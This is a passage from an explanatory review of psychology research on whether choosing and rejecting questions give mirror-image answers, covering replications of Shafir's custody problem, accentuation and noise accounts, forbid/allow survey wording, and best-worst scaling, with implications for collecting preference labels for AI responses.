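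Chandrashekar and Feldman answer that this is what the 2021 article concluded. It reported no consistent support for the original findings, said that compatibility remained possible and recommended developing new materials. They also doubt that anyone can predict which findings will age badly. Their team has completed more than 120 replications of classic studies, mostly with the original wording, and reports a success rate above 60%. One of the successes was a 1997 study by Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky on how people think about money and inflation. All four of its problems replicated, even though they used dollar amounts and economic terms from the 1990s.

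This is a fair reply to the claim that old materials generally fail, but a weaker one to the specific claim about the custody case, for which there are now ratings and two successful rewrites. A finding about inflation may still hold after prices change because the relations between the amounts stay the same. Shafir's effect depends on a delicate balance between two descriptions, which a modest change in how people see either one can upset.

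Shafir and Cheek also want replicators to work with the original researchers where possible. Chandrashekar and Feldman point to evidence that this seldom helps. Researchers in a later project, Many Labs 5, revised and reran ten replication designs that the original authors had criticised in advance. The revised designs gave almost the same effect sizes as the criticised ones. However, the custody case did replicate with Shafir and Cheek's changes, after failing without them.

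In their rejoinder, Chandrashekar and Feldman point out that Shafir and Cheek published rewritten versions of only one of the eight problems. They also object that Shafir and Cheek preregistered the new experiments but not how they would select the features or where they would draw the line between neutral, good and bad.

The ratings support the second criticism. For the first new version, Shafir and Cheek describe Parent B's good features as those rated 2.23 or higher and the bad ones as those rated −0.92 or lower. Light working hours scored exactly 2.23, and not being very strict about household rules scored exactly −0.92, so the limits look like a description of the finished problem rather than a rule for building it. The second version doesn't meet these limits, since Parent A's average health scored 1.74 and Parent B's minor health problems scored close to zero, yet that version still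 gave a sum of 119. The effect evidently doesn't need perfectly neutral features, but this is a problem for the theory because nobody knows how attractive a plain option can become before the effect disappears.

Chandrashekar and Feldman's deeper worry is that the theory might become impossible to refute. If researchers can blame every failure on features that have changed their meaning, then only a successful experiment can show that its materials were suitable. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people rate the features without seeing either the choosing or the rejecting question. They could set the limits first, build dozens of pairs, and use the ratings to predict which pairs should have sums above 100. The theory would fail if the ratings did not predict the sums. Shafir and Cheek's experiments begin to test the theory in this way, since both could have failed, but two versions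 of one story are too few to test a general rule.

Whether Shafir's results replicate depends on what counts as a replication. The original custody text no longer gives the original result, but the pattern recurs in that story when researchers adjust the descriptions to suit current participants. The two-lottery problems produced the pattern again without any adjustment.

For preference labels, results from unadjusted materials matter more, because developers don't rate the features of two AI responses and balance them before showing the responses to a rater. The 2021 rerun is closer to this situation than the rewritten problems are, because nobody had adjusted its materials to suit the people who answered. Its two-option sums ranged from 80 to 119, falling on both sides of 100. On that evidence, a developer could expect the two questions to disagree for some pairs, but could not assume that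 the response with more striking strengths and weaknesses would always have the higher sum.

Independent evidence on the rewritten problems is still missing. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online database, lists three replications of *Choosing versus rejecting*, two as failed and Shafir and Cheek's as mixed. It lists no replication of Shafir and Cheek's new problems, though its editors warn that a missing entry means only that they haven't indexed an attempt. Shafir wrote in 2018 that he and Cheek had found the original pattern "easy to replicate" in a working paper. Their 2024 commentary cites a fuller paper, *Further exploring choosing versus rejecting*, without naming a journal. It refers readers there for several more problems, including a revised vacation problem, and for the details of their failed rerun. Chandrashekar and Feldman have asked them to post all their materials and data,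 including those from the failed attempts.

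## Why would choosing and rejecting give different answers?

Compatibility predicts that an enriched option's choose-plus-reject sum will exceed 100, so it can't explain the sum of 80 that Chandrashekar and colleagues found for the unpopular council candidate. Accentuation, the main rival hypothesis, predicts both that result and the high sums for the two-lottery problems. The accentuation hypothesis came from an experiment whose results contradicted Shafir's.

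### Opposite results and one explanation

In 1995, Yoav Ganzach gave people three job candidates at a time and had them choose or reject one. According to Chen's 2015 Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Selection Versus Rejection*, one candidate was enriched, one was impoverished and the third was a filler who was clearly not the intended answer. People favoured the enriched candidates more when rejecting than when choosing. Ganzach attributed this to people having to live with what they choose but not with what they reject, which makes them more critical when choosing and draws their attention to bad features. In Shafir's model, this would mean that bad features weigh more when choosing than when rejecting, the opposite of what compatibility predicts.

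Two years later, the psychologist Douglas Wedell noticed that the enriched options were generally the more popular ones in Shafir's problems and the less popular ones in Ganzach's. A single rule could explain both sets of results. If differences between the options count for more when people choose than when they reject, the favourite will have a larger lead under the choosing question, whether or not it is the enriched option. Wedell thought the differences count for more in choosing because people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection.

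Wedell tested the idea on 26 problems in which the average preference for the enriched option ranged from about 30% to 70%. For each problem, Wedell plotted the share of people who preferred the enriched option under each question against the average of the two shares. Compatibility predicts two parallel lines, with the choosing line higher. Accentuation predicts that the lines cross, with the choosing line steeper. The slopes were 1.20 for choosing and 0.82 for rejecting, so a 10-percentage-point increase in the average share went with an increase of about 12 points among choosers and 8 among rejecters.

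Chen points out that these slopes depend on each other. The horizontal axis is the average of the two shares, so the slopes must add up to about 2. Algebra shows that the choosing line is steeper whenever the shares vary more across problems under the choosing question than under the rejecting question. Wedell's method tests whether choosing separates good options from bad ones more sharply than rejecting does.

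### Two changes to the same formula

The Bradley-Terry formula makes the difference between the two hypotheses precise. Let G be the enriched option's extra good features and B its extra bad ones. The gap between the two options' scores is then

gap = s × (G − w × B)

and the probability of preferring the enriched option is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). In Shafir's model, only the weight on bad features, w, mattered, because people always picked the option with the higher value. Here, the size of the gap matters too, and s controls how strongly people respond to it. Under compatibility, w is larger when people reject. Under accentuation, s is larger when they choose.

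The table shows four invented cases. In the compatibility cases, bad features have a weight of 0.8 when choosing and 1.6 when rejecting, and s is fixed at 1. In the accentuation cases, the overall difference is 1 point, and s is 1.2 when choosing and 0.6 when rejecting.

| Enriched option | Gap when choosing | Gap when rejecting | Chosen | Rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility, G = 2 and B = 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 69% | 60% | 129 |
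| Compatibility, G = 2 and B = 4 | −1.2 | −4.4 | 23% | 99% | 122 |
| Accentuation, better by 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 77% | 35% | 112 |
| Accentuation, worse by 1 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 23% | 65% | 88 |

In the first row, the gap is 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.8 when choosing and 2 − 1.6 × 1.5 = −0.4 when rejecting. A gap of −0.4 gives a 40% chance of keeping the enriched option, so 60% reject it.

The second and fourth rows show why an unpopular enriched option is a good test. In both rows, 23% of people choose it, but the sum is 122 under compatibility and 88 under accentuation. The votes on the council candidate followed the compatibility pattern in 1993 and the accentuation pattern in 2021.

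The hypotheses also differ when neither option is enriched. If one option has more good features than the other and the same bad ones, B is zero, so w has no effect. Compatibility then predicts a sum of exactly 100, while accentuation still predicts a higher sum for the better option.

*Mean and Variability Effects in Decision Framing* (Greenacre, 2016) reports an experiment close to this one. The 102 participants each judged either eight airline flights or eight car rentals, which varied in ordinary features such as price, luggage allowance and insurance. They saw all 28 possible pairs twice, once to choose and once to reject, and half of them rejected first. When people rejected, the most popular flight won on average 0.66 fewer of its seven comparisons, and the least popular won 0.64 more. The car rentals also moved towards the middle, and six of the eight changed significantly. Accentuation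 predicts this pattern. The features weren't purely good ones, so compatibility might have affected some pairs, but it doesn't explain why popular products did worse and unpopular ones did better.

Both hypotheses could be true at once, since s and w could both change with the question. Ganzach now recommends treating them as separate processes. In Ganzach's view, compatibility depends on how widely an option's features range from good to bad, accentuation depends on how good they are on average, and the result depends on which process is stronger.

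### How noise produces the same pattern

People don't have to exaggerate differences when choosing for s to be larger. Rejecting may simply be harder, so that people make more random errors. Ganzach's appendix shows how this noisy rejection would affect the sum. Suppose that 50 + x percent of people truly prefer option A and that they choose without error. When they reject, noise pulls the share who keep A back towards 50% by r points, to 50 + x − r. The share who reject A is therefore 50 − x + r, and

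sum for A = (50 + x) + (50 − x + r) = 100 + r

The sum for the less popular option is 100 − r. If 77% prefer A and noise removes 12 points, then 35% reject A and the sum for A is 112. This matches the third row of the table, so we can't tell from percentages like these whether people exaggerate differences when choosing or make more mistakes when rejecting.

Some people asked to reject a response might guess, and others might misread the question and click on the one they want to keep. Misreading lowers the measured preference twice as much as guessing, because guesses split evenly between the two responses on average, while misreading reverses a person's answer. About 44% of the rejecting group would have to guess, or 22% would have to misread, to lower a true preference of 77% by 12 points.

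Chen found that misreading is common, especially when people are asked to reject. In four online experiments, people began with a practice question about two lotteries, one certain to win $60 and the other certain to lose $60. On average, 1.2% of the choosing groups and 12.7% of the rejecting groups answered incorrectly. In a laboratory experiment where people had to think aloud, 12 of the 20 people in the rejecting group began by choosing instead, until Chen corrected them. Nobody in the choosing group made the opposite mistake. People may also deliberately turn one question into the other. Chen cites Shafir's finding that 59% of one group reported rephrasing the rejecting question as a choosing question, while 14% reported doing the reverse.

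Chen's experiments used Wedell's 26 problems and four new ones about gambles. The table gives the slopes for the two questions, calculated using Wedell's method.

| Setting | Participants | Choosing slope | Rejecting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students online, plain instructions | 250 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Students in the lab, thinking aloud | 40 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| MTurk workers, clearer instructions | 604 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
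| Students online, clearer instructions | 601 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Students in the lab, with eye tracking | 48 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| MTurk workers, with a time limit | 606 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| MTurk workers, with a forced wait | 600 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The choosing slope was significantly steeper than the rejecting slope in every experiment except the one where people thought aloud. Misreading seems to explain only part of the difference. Among students online, the gap between the slopes fell from 0.61 to 0.35 when Chen highlighted the words "choose" and "reject", warned people who failed the practice question and halved the number of problems. The gap was still 0.40 in the eye-tracking experiment, where students had done the practice question and Chen had reminded them of the task.

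Chen also ranked the problems by how attractive the enriched option was and calculated the sums as Shafir did. The average sum was 94 in the bottom third, 98 in the middle third and 104 in the top third. If compatibility had a noticeable effect, it should have shown up in the middle third, where the options were most evenly matched and a small change in weights could have changed the decision.

In *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect* (2017), the journal version of this work, Chen and Proctor conclude that the difference comes from mental effort and not from Wedell's need for justification. On this view, people spend some of their effort understanding the rejecting question and have less left for comparing the options. The decision times mostly fit this explanation. In the first experiment, for instance, people took 27.9 seconds per problem to reject and 25.2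 to choose.

The experiments with time limits fit this explanation less well. If the rejecting group lacked mental resources, a time limit should have widened the gap and a forced wait should have narrowed it. In both conditions, the gap didn't differ significantly from the one among MTurk workers without time constraints, even though average decision times ranged from 12 to 31 seconds. Chen infers that the process is relatively automatic, but then it's less clear why effort should matter. In the think-aloud experiment, the gap may have disappeared because Chen corrected people who misread the question, or because both groups had to justify their answers, which would support Wedell. With only 20 people in each group, Chen could also have missed a modest difference.

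### The 2021 answers

Chandrashekar and colleagues tested accentuation on the seven two-option problems in their rerun. Their regression used the question asked, the enriched option's overall popularity and the interaction of the two to predict whether a person preferred that option. Across 7,182 answers, the interaction was very strong (χ² = 127.7). In the formula that reproduces the published percentages, the slope for popularity is 6.97 for choosing and 3.02 for rejecting. (The article's table appears to swap the labels of the two questions.) A 10-point rise in overall popularity added about 0.70 to the log-odds of preferring the enriched option among choosers, but only 0.30 among rejecters.

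Overall popularity is calculated from the same answers that the regression predicts, so the argument is somewhat circular. In a second regression, Chandrashekar and colleagues used each person's ratings of the two options, from "very bad" to "very good", and found a similarly strong interaction. These ratings are not fully independent either, because people gave them after deciding and may have adjusted them to fit their decisions. Chen avoided this problem by collecting ratings from 300 other people, who saw one option at a time. The slope was again steeper for choosing than for rejecting.

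In the 2021 ratings, the choosing and rejecting groups scored the enriched options almost the same, with differences of at most 0.09 standard deviations. People in the two groups seem to have had similar opinions of the options, even where their decisions differed a lot. Noisy rejection predicts this, and compatibility might too, if its extra weight on bad features disappears as soon as people have answered the rejecting question.

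In six of the seven problems, the rejecting group was closer to 50% than the choosing group. If each group were equally likely to be closer, the rejecting group would be closer in at least six of the seven about 6% of the time. The sizes of the differences are more striking. The table's third column shows what would happen if rejecting halved the choosing group's distance from 50%. This column is a new calculation from the published percentages, and the factor of one half was chosen after looking at the results for problems 4, 5 and 7.

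| Problem | Chose the enriched option | Would keep it if the distance halved | Actually kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parent for custody | 54.3% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| 2. Vacation spot | 44.4% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| 3. College course | 54.5% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| 4. Two lotteries, larger prizes | 81.7% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| 5. Two lotteries, smaller prizes | 85.2% | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| 6. Ice cream flavour | 56.4% | 53.2% | 53.1% |
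| 7. Candidate for town council president | 9.3% | 29.7% | 29.1% |

A single factor predicts the observed share to within 3 percentage points in every problem except the college course, where rejecting meant postponing. Problems 1, 2 and 6 are weak evidence, because the choosing group was already so close to 50% that almost any factor would fit. Problems 4, 5 and 7 are stronger evidence. The more popular option's lead shrank by roughly half in all three, even though one problem involved council candidates and the other two involved lotteries, and the enriched option was very popular in two of them and very unpopular in the third.

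For noise to halve the lead, half of the rejecting group would have to guess, or a quarter would have to misread. Chen's misreading rate of 12.7% would remove only about a quarter of the lead, so either MTurk workers misread more often in 2021, when nobody warned them, or other errors added to the effect. Ganzach suggests that these workers were less motivated, and probably had less verbal ability, than Shafir's Princeton students. This might explain why accentuation was so prominent in the rerun, but no one gave both groups the same test, so the comparison is a guess.

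### Can the majority change sides?

Noise can move a preference towards 50% but not past it. In the formula, multiplying the gap by a smaller positive number never changes its sign. In Ganzach's derivation, r can't exceed x, because once r equals x everyone is in effect guessing. So if noise is the only cause, a majority should never both choose and reject the same option, apart from sampling error. Under compatibility, a majority can do both, as in the first row of the table of invented cases.

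Shafir and Cheek's first new custody problem passes this test. In the choosing group, 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent, while 57% of the roughly 280 people in the rejecting group denied it. That 57% is about 2.3 standard errors above 50% (calculated here from the percentages), a gap that would occur by chance about once in 50 tries if the rejecting group were evenly split. In their second version, 67% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 52% denied it. The 52% is only about 0.7 standard errors above 50%, so noise could explain it.

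One clear crossing in two attempts is modest evidence of something beyond noise. A majority could also change sides in three ways that don't involve compatibility.

The two questions could give different answers if most people slightly favour Parent B and a minority strongly favour Parent A. A little confusion could then make the first group's answers close to guesses without affecting the second group's, and Parent B would lose the majority. For Parent B's share to fall from 71% to 43% this way, however, the people who slightly favour B would have to make no errors when choosing but reject B about 40% of the time when rejecting, while the other 29% made no errors on either question. It's hard to see why weak preferences would produce no errors under one question and so many under the other.

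Misreading could also reverse a majority, but only if more than half of the group misread the question. Here, about two-thirds would have had to misread it, and Shafir and Cheek had already excluded people who failed an attention check.

Finally, people may tend to pick whichever option comes first, which could also explain why the majority changed sides in Klein and colleagues' replication. Ganzach lists that study among those that accentuation explains, but accentuation alone can't move a majority across 50%. A tendency to pick the first option would have to shift each group's answers by 14 points to fully explain Shafir and Cheek's sum of 128.

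Ganzach claims more broadly that accentuation explains the results in *Choosing versus rejecting* as well as compatibility does. This is true of every problem except the one about council candidates, where the rejecting group was further from an even split than the choosing group by more than three and a half standard errors. For accentuation to explain this, differences would have to count almost twice as much when *rejecting* as when choosing.

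Ganzach calls for a preregistered experiment with unpopular enriched options. It would be more informative if the researchers gave every participant a practice question and corrected those who misread it, because confusion would then be a much less likely explanation for a sum below 100.

### What people attend to

The compatibility hypothesis is about how people weight features, so researchers have looked for signs that people consider different features when choosing and rejecting. In Chen's think-aloud recordings, people mentioned an option's good features in about 16 of the 30 problems under both questions, but they mentioned bad features in 9.5 problems when choosing and 11.8 when rejecting. This supports Shafir's proposal that bad features get more attention when people reject, but not his proposal that good features get more when they choose. The difference had no visible effect on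 decisions, since the choosing and rejecting slopes were nearly equal in this experiment, unlike in the others.

Eye tracking gives little support for such a shift. Chen's 48 participants did not look at good features more when choosing or at bad ones more when rejecting. Each look lasted slightly longer when they rejected (217 milliseconds versus 211), which may reflect greater effort. Greenacre tracked the eyes of 30 students comparing flights and found that they divided their time among the features nearly the same way under both questions. For example, they spent 14.4% of it on price when choosing and 14.8% when rejecting. People could still give a bad feature more weight without looking at it longer, so these results are stronger evidence against a shift in attention than against a shift in weights.

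The question does seem to affect which *option* people look at. Yoon and Venkatraman (2025), in a paper also titled *Choosing Versus Rejecting*, review studies in which people saw pairs of faces or scenes and picked the one they liked more or the one they disliked more. People looked longer at whichever item they were about to pick, even when picking the one they disliked, but this bias was stronger when they were asked which they liked. Yoon and Venkatraman found a similar difference with consumer goods. People also had stronger preferences afterwards for items they had chosen than for items they had not rejected. Both findings fit the idea that choosing separates the options more sharply than rejecting does.

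In *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, Laran and Wilcox (2011) propose a third explanation, which is that people who choose think mainly about the option they already lean towards, while people who reject think mainly about the other one and may be won over by its good features. In their first experiment, 163 students compared an apartment for $850 a month with one for $940 that was close to nightlife. The more expensive apartment was the initial favourite, and 75.6% picked it when choosing, but only 30.6% kept it when rejecting. Other students first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "frugal" and "bargain", which made the cheaper apartment the favourite. Of these, 63.9% picked it when choosing and 36.0% kept it when rejecting.

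Noise can't explain why these majorities changed sides by such a wide margin. The apartments also don't look like an enriched and an impoverished option, since each has one obvious advantage. When students listed the features they had considered, those in the first condition recalled 5.1 indulgent and 3.0 sensible features if they had chosen, but 3.3 indulgent and 4.6 sensible features if they had rejected. Across both conditions, students recalled about twice as many bad features when rejecting (1.9) as when choosing (0.9), which supports Shafir's idea as well.

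However, some of the percentages are what we would expect if the rejecting group had misread the question and picked the option they preferred. In the second condition, 63.9% of one group chose the cheaper apartment and 64.0% of the other rejected it. In another experiment, in which one student would really receive the prize, 64.0% chose an iPad over $300 and 63.6% rejected it. Laran and Wilcox let people revise their answers 45 minutes later, and only two of the 240 did, but someone who misread the question once could misread it again. Other results are harder to explain by misreading. The rejecting group recalled different features from the choosing group, though people who misread would have recalled the same ones. And when Laran and Wilcox raised the cash to $350, the share rejecting the iPad rose to 87.9%. If those people had misread the question and were choosing, the extra cash should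 have made them pick the iPad less often.

Even if the explanation is right for these students, reversals this large can't be typical, because none of the seven majorities switched to the other option in the 2021 rerun.

Another experiment by Laran and Wilcox is hard to reconcile with the effort explanation. They had 274 students memorise a number while deciding about the same apartments. With four digits to remember, 68.4% of the choosing group picked the nightlife apartment and 40.0% of the rejecting group kept it. With nine digits, the figures were 52.8% and 68.9%. The extra load moved the choosing group towards an even split, as expected if it made people guess. But it moved the rejecting group past 50% and back to the original favourite, which more guessing can't explain.

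Sokolova and Krishna (2016), in *Take It or Leave It*, disagree more directly with noisy rejection, arguing that rejecting makes people think more carefully. One of their tests uses a well-known problem about a disease outbreak, in which people tend to prefer a safe programme when they read about lives saved and a risky one when they read about deaths. People's preferences were more consistent across the two descriptions when they rejected a programme than when they chose one. Careful thought could produce this result, but so could noise, because more guessing would move answers towards an even split under both descriptions and so make them more alike. Longer decision times are also ambiguous, since careful people and confused people both take longer.

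Rejecting may not always be the harder task. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* (Meloy and Russo, 2004) varied whether the options were good or bad overall. People saw larger differences between good options and felt more certain when choosing than when rejecting, but the reverse was true when the options were uniformly bad. Chen adds that people in that study more often turned one question into the other when the question did not match the options, such as when they had to reject one of two good options.

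*Rejecting a bad option feels like choosing a good one* (Perfecto et al., 2017) reports a similar pattern in studies with 4,151 participants. People were more confident, and expected more agreement from others, when they chose between attractive faces or rejected one of two unattractive ones. These measures capture how a decision feels, and confident people can still be inconsistent. But if easier decisions are also more accurate, which question is noisier will depend on the options. Asking which of two poor responses is worse could then give less noisy answers than asking which is better.

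## Do other pairs of opposite questions give mirror-image answers?

In 1978, Tversky and Gati reported a mismatch similar to the one in Shafir's later article, but in a task where nobody takes or gives up anything. For *Studies of Similarity*, they showed students in Israel 20 sets of four countries. Each set contained a well-known pair, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and a less familiar pair, such as Paraguay and Ecuador. One group of 30 students picked the pair whose countries were more similar, and another group of 30 picked the pair whose countries were more different.

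On average, 59.1% picked the well-known pair as more similar and 54.4% picked it as more different. These percentages add up to 113.5, compared with an average of about 117 for Shafir's eight problems.

### More similar and more different

Tversky and Gati's explanation works like compatibility. In their model, two things seem more similar the more features they share and less similar the more features only one of them has. Shared features get extra weight when people judge similarity, and unshared features when they judge difference:

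similarity = m × shared − unshared

difference = unshared − n × shared, with m larger than n

Students know a lot about a well-known pair, so it tends to have more features of both kinds. It wins both comparisons when

n < (extra unshared ÷ extra shared) < m

This has the same form as the condition in Shafir's model.

Noise doesn't explain the results well. If one of the two questions merely produced more random answers, the sum would be about 100 in sets where the two pairs are evenly matched. We can identify these sets by averaging the share of people who picked the well-known pair as more similar and the share who did not pick it as more different. This average is between 40% and 60% in four of the 20 sets.

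| Well-known pair | Less familiar pair | Well-known pair is more similar | Well-known pair is more different | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and East Germany | Ceylon and Nepal | 66.7% | 70.0% | 136.7 |
| South and North Korea | Nigeria and Zaire | 63.3% | 60.0% | 123.3 |
| Australia and South Africa | Iceland and New Zealand | 57.1% | 60.0% | 117.1 |
| Portugal and Spain | Tunis and Morocco | 55.2% | 73.3% | 128.5 |

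All four sums are well above 100. In six of the 20 sets, a majority picked the well-known pair under both questions, and in no set did a majority pick the less familiar pair under both. Sampling error around an even split should have produced some cases of each kind.

A change of weights could explain these numbers, but so could a habit of picking the more familiar pair. A student who knows almost nothing about Ceylon or Nepal may pick the two Germanies under either question because they can think of something to say about them. That would raise both percentages without any change in how the student weighs shared and unshared features.

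The mismatch also seems to depend on having to pick. When people rated the similarity and the difference of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, the two sets of ratings correlated at −0.98, almost a perfect mirror image. Tversky and Gati cite an earlier experiment with pairs of letters that found the same correlation. However, ratings that cover a wide range can correlate this strongly even if the weights shift a little. In the chapter's next study, which also used 21 pairs, average similarity ran from about 3 for the Soviet Union and Israel to 17 for the United States and Canada. A small shift in weights would hardly change the order of pairs so widely spread, but it could change which of two closely matched pairs people pick.

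### More confident and more insecure

Downs and Shafir (1999), in *Why some are perceived as more confident and more insecure*, tested the same idea on judgments about people. Participants said which of two people a word described better. Half got a word such as "confident", and the other half got its opposite, "insecure". The enriched option was the person participants knew more about.

| People compared | Participants | Average sum for the enriched option |
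|---|---|---|
| Two students, from short descriptions | 253 | 109 |
| Two artists, from short descriptions | 64 | 116 |
| Famous people, six pairs | 200 | 108 |
| Oneself and one's resident adviser | 244 | 109 |
| Famous people, twelve pairs | 69 | 110 |

The averages are modest but consistent. The best-known single result is from the six pairs of famous people. Shafir and Cheek report that 61% judged Ronald Reagan more confident than John Major, and 71% judged him more insecure. These percentages sum to 132, which is more than three standard errors above 100 if about 50 people answered each question, as the design implies for equal groups. This was one of 18 comparisons in that study, four of which had sums below 100.

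Two other comparisons help to distinguish a change in weights from a difference in noise. Whoopi Goldberg was the clear favourite for "confident" (90%, against 20% for "insecure"), and Woody Allen was the clear favourite for "insecure" (88%, against 31% for "confident"). If the only difference were that answers were less noisy for one word, one person's two percentages should have added up to more than 100 and the other's to less, but the totals were 110 and 119. Goldberg's excess over 100 could easily be chance, but together the two results lean towards a change in weights.

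Familiarity is a problem here too. Downs and Shafir checked for it in the written descriptions by adding a word that plainly fitted the lesser-known person, and only 2% and 4% of participants applied it to the person with the fuller description. So people weren't blindly picking that person, but they could still have leaned that way when they had no real opinion, which was probably common. When Downs and Shafir asked people to explain their picks among the twelve famous pairs, people gave no reason for about 31% of them, either leaving the space blank or writing that they did not know.

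The reasons people did give support compatibility. About 84% of those that a rater could classify matched the word in the question rather than its opposite, and 74% were about the better-known person. When people picked the lesser-known person, only about half of their reasons were about that person, and the rest were about the celebrity they had not picked.

A simpler reading, though, is that the words in each pair are not strict opposites. Downs and Shafir describe an earlier problem about two businessmen. Mike gives money to charity and volunteers at weekends, but he also smokes in public and flirts with employees. Jon plays racquetball and reads suspense novels. Half of 117 Princeton students were asked who was more moral, and 52% of them chose Mike. The other half were asked who was more immoral, and 72% chose Mike. A student who takes "more moral" to mean "has done more good things"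 and "more immoral" to mean "has done more bad things" should pick Mike both times. To reverse the first question without changing the criterion, one would have to ask who was *less* moral. Raters could change criterion in the same way when asked for the worse response rather than the less good one.

Downs and Shafir have some evidence on whether people mean two different things by opposite words. In one survey, 69% agreed that a person could at least sometimes be both more moral and more immoral than another. But when 82 students compared themselves with their adviser and saw both opposite words on the same page, the average sum was 105.5, not significantly above 100, compared with 118 when separate groups saw the same words. Students who thought of the two words as separate criteria would have had no reason to avoid giving the same answer twice. Most of them apparently saw a contradiction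 when they saw both questions, which supports Shafir's reason for putting the two questions to separate groups.

An exact rerun of either experiment would now be hard to interpret. Shafir and Cheek use the celebrity study as their example of dated materials, and they discuss rerunning it only hypothetically. The country sets have aged even more, since East Germany, the Soviet Union, Zaire and Upper Volta no longer exist under those names. *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments* (2018) applies the same model to judgments of likelihood, but it cites the 1970s experiment for the mismatch between similarity and difference. Given what happened to the custody case, it would be unwise to treat either result as settled on the original data alone.

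### Forbidding and not allowing

Surveys provide an example with a much stronger replication record. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans surveyed said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing the speeches and forbidding them sound like the same policy.

In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reran this experiment for Many Labs 1 (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*), the forerunner of the project that later failed to replicate the custody case. They asked 6,292 people in 36 samples about their own countries. The effect was significant in the direction Rugg found in 81% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none, and its size varied no more between samples than chance would predict.

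The article originally reported an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.96 because of a coding error. A 2019 correction lowered it to 0.76, compared with 0.46 for Rugg's study. However, the corrected test statistic converts to only about 0.47 using the method that reproduces the article's other yes-or-no effects. Both 0.76 and 0.47 are larger than Shafir's original 0.38.

A person's opinion of the speeches may be the same under both wordings. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, investigated whether the wording changes the attitude that people call to mind or only how they turn it into an answer. The evidence favours the second explanation. Holleman concludes in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* (2006) that people translate similar attitudes into different answers, and that both questions measure the attitude equally validly.

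The usual explanation is that "forbid" is a strong word, so people must oppose something more strongly to say "forbid" than to say "not allow". On this account, 46% of people in Rugg's figures were opposed enough to forbid the speeches, and another 16% were unwilling to allow them but also unwilling to forbid them. "Yes, allow" may also sound like an endorsement, so people with moderate views answer "no" to both questions.

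In ten experiments, Holleman (2006) found that these extreme connotations are only part of the explanation. Answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings, so different people use the same answer to express different things. This vagueness resembles noise, because it makes the "allow" wording a less uniform measure than the other.

A comparison between two responses has no such points on a line. A rater has to name the worse response even when both seem harmless, and the better one even when both seem terrible. Only the difference between the two matters, so the strength of the word "worse" should cancel out. The forbid/allow asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that choosing and rejecting will disagree, even though it is very reliable.

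Which of two opposite questions raters are asked matters more when they judge one response at a time. They could easily draw the line between harmful and safe responses in a different place when asked "Is this response harmful?" than when asked "Is this response safe?" The same could happen with comparisons if the interface lets raters skip a pair when neither response is bad enough to be called worse.

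### The same wording put to language models

Researchers have also tried these survey questions on language models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues gave "allow" and "forbid" versions of questions to nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Each question had lettered options, and the models had to answer with a single letter. Tjuatja and colleagues tested separately for the effect of option order, because a model's tendency to choose A could otherwise be mistaken for a response to the word "forbid".

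A tendency to say yes or no would be just as misleading. People often agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. If this bias were the main influence in Rugg's study, people would have said yes too often to both questions, and more of them would have supported forbidding the speeches than refused to allow them. Instead, fewer supported forbidding them. But a model that tended to answer "no" would reproduce the human pattern even if the strength of the word "forbid" had no effect on its answers.

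*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for this kind of bias on nine tasks in English, German and Polish. All the models in both studies are now several generations old, but the problem also applies to newer models, because a "forbid" and "allow" test can't separate a preference for "no" from a reaction to the verb. Survey designers commonly advise against yes-or-no questions because of acquiescence. Braun gives the example of asking "Is the weather good or bad?" instead of "Is the weather good?" Asking which of two responses is better follows the same advice.

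### The best and the worst of a set

Best-worst scaling comes closest to how developers treat preference labels, because it deliberately combines the two kinds of answer. Participants see a set of items, often four, and pick the best and the worst. If they pick A as best and D as worst, we know the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is often the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as best minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst.

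Researchers in health and environmental economics use best-worst scaling, which has also spread to language annotation. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad used it to measure how positive or negative words and phrases are, and found it more reliable than ratings. That result doesn't show that best and worst picks agree. Even if worst picks depended on different features from best picks, a second round of annotation would contain the same mixture of the two and could produce nearly the same scores.

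The standard model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to larger sets. If item i has a score v_i, then

P(i is picked as best) = exp(v_i) / sum of exp(v_j) over all items j

P(i is picked as worst) = exp(−v_i) / sum of exp(−v_j) over all items j

The formula for worst picks differs from the one for best picks only by a minus sign on the scores. For three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0, people should pick them as best 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The percentages for worst are the same in reverse order, so the lowest item should be picked as worst 67% of the time. If worst picks were noisy enough to halve every score, that figure would fall to 51%.

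With two items, the model is equivalent to the assumption that choosing and rejecting give complementary labels. Most best-worst scaling studies make this assumption without testing it. If each item has known features, researchers can easily test it by estimating the weight of each feature twice, once from the best picks and once from the worst picks. Here are some invented weights for AI responses.

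| Feature of the response | Weight from best picks | Worst picks, only noisier | Worst picks, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adds useful detail | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contains an error | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

Every weight in the third column is half as large as in the second, so the features matter in the same proportions but people are less predictable. The fourth column can't be produced by multiplying the second by a single number, because an error counts for more than answering the question in the fourth column but for less among the best picks in the second. Plotting one set of weights against the other would show the difference, since the points fall on a straight line through zero when the two sets differ only in noise.

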